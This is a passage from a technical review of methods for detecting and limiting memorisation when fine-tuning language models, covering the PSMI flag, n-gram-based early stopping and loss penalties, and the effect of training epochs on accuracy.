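A value twice as common under the example's own label contributes log 2. If the label makes no difference, the contribution is zero. The method flags examples with a PSMI of zero or less.

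Dentan and colleagues tested this on three models, each with about seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned for one epoch on multiple-choice datasets. They counted an example as memorised if, according to a test based on 100 other models, it was at least 55 times more likely to come from the training set than not. On average, the flag marked 65.8% of memorised examples and, wrongly, 23.3% of the rest. The prediction took about as much computation as two-thirds of an epoch, compared with 100 epochs for the full test.

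Precision is a problem here as well. In one setting, only 2.8% of examples met the definition of memorised. At the average error rates, 1,000 examples would produce about 18 correct flags and 226 false ones. That may be acceptable for privacy, where missing a sensitive record is worse than checking a harmless one, but it makes the flag a poor basis for deleting data. An example's ordinary loss at the same checkpoint worked almost as well as PSMI, with an AUC of 77.2% against 77.6% in one comparison. Both measures pick out examples that are hard to classify, so using either to predict fragility would require the same check for difficulty as any other score.

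For models that generate text, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tracked verbatim recall in models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. After every epoch, they prompted it with 12 to 20 tokens of a training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. They also calculated a partial score, the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences (n-grams) in the true continuation that appeared anywhere in the model's output. Texts that the model memorised usually had higher partial scores in the epoch before.

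This gives a simple rule for early stopping, which is to end training when the average partial score on the fine-tuning set exceeds 20%. Slack and Al Moubayed also tried adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σ max(0, p_fine-tuned(g) − p_base(g) − τ)²

Here g is an n-gram, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is the increase in probability that the developer allows. If the base model gives a phrase a probability of 0.1, the fine-tuned model gives it 0.6, and τ is 0.2, the phrase adds 0.3² = 0.09 times λ. They compared both methods with Goldfish loss, an existing method that leaves some tokens out of the loss. These are averages over six models:

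| Training method | Texts memorised (%) | Gap to the best task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | – |
| Early stopping by n-gram score | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| N-gram penalty | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1 | 5.2 |

Slack and Al Moubayed report that the penalty cut memorisation by up to 40% compared with their early-stopping rule. The averages in the table show a 34% reduction. Compared with ordinary training, the reduction is about 70%.

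Neither this study nor the one by Dentan and colleagues tested altered problems, so a reduction in verbatim memorisation is not yet evidence of better robustness. A model might stop reciting a worked solution but still store its final answer. If that answer is a single token, it contains no four-token sequence for the score to detect.

Stopping early can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions for a fixed number of training steps. Olmo3-7B averaged 38.4% on three difficult benchmarks after 128 epochs on 400 examples, compared with 17.2% after one epoch on 51,200 examples. Gains levelled off once the model had memorised the training text. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish answers, since models trained for one epoch completed only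 24% of their responses. The best stopping point also varied. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

A developer should therefore choose the number of epochs by measuring accuracy on both ordinary and altered validation problems. The final test needs new problems and at least one type of alteration that the developer didn't use to choose the repair or the number of epochs. Otherwise, the model could have learned to handle only the alterations used in making those choices.
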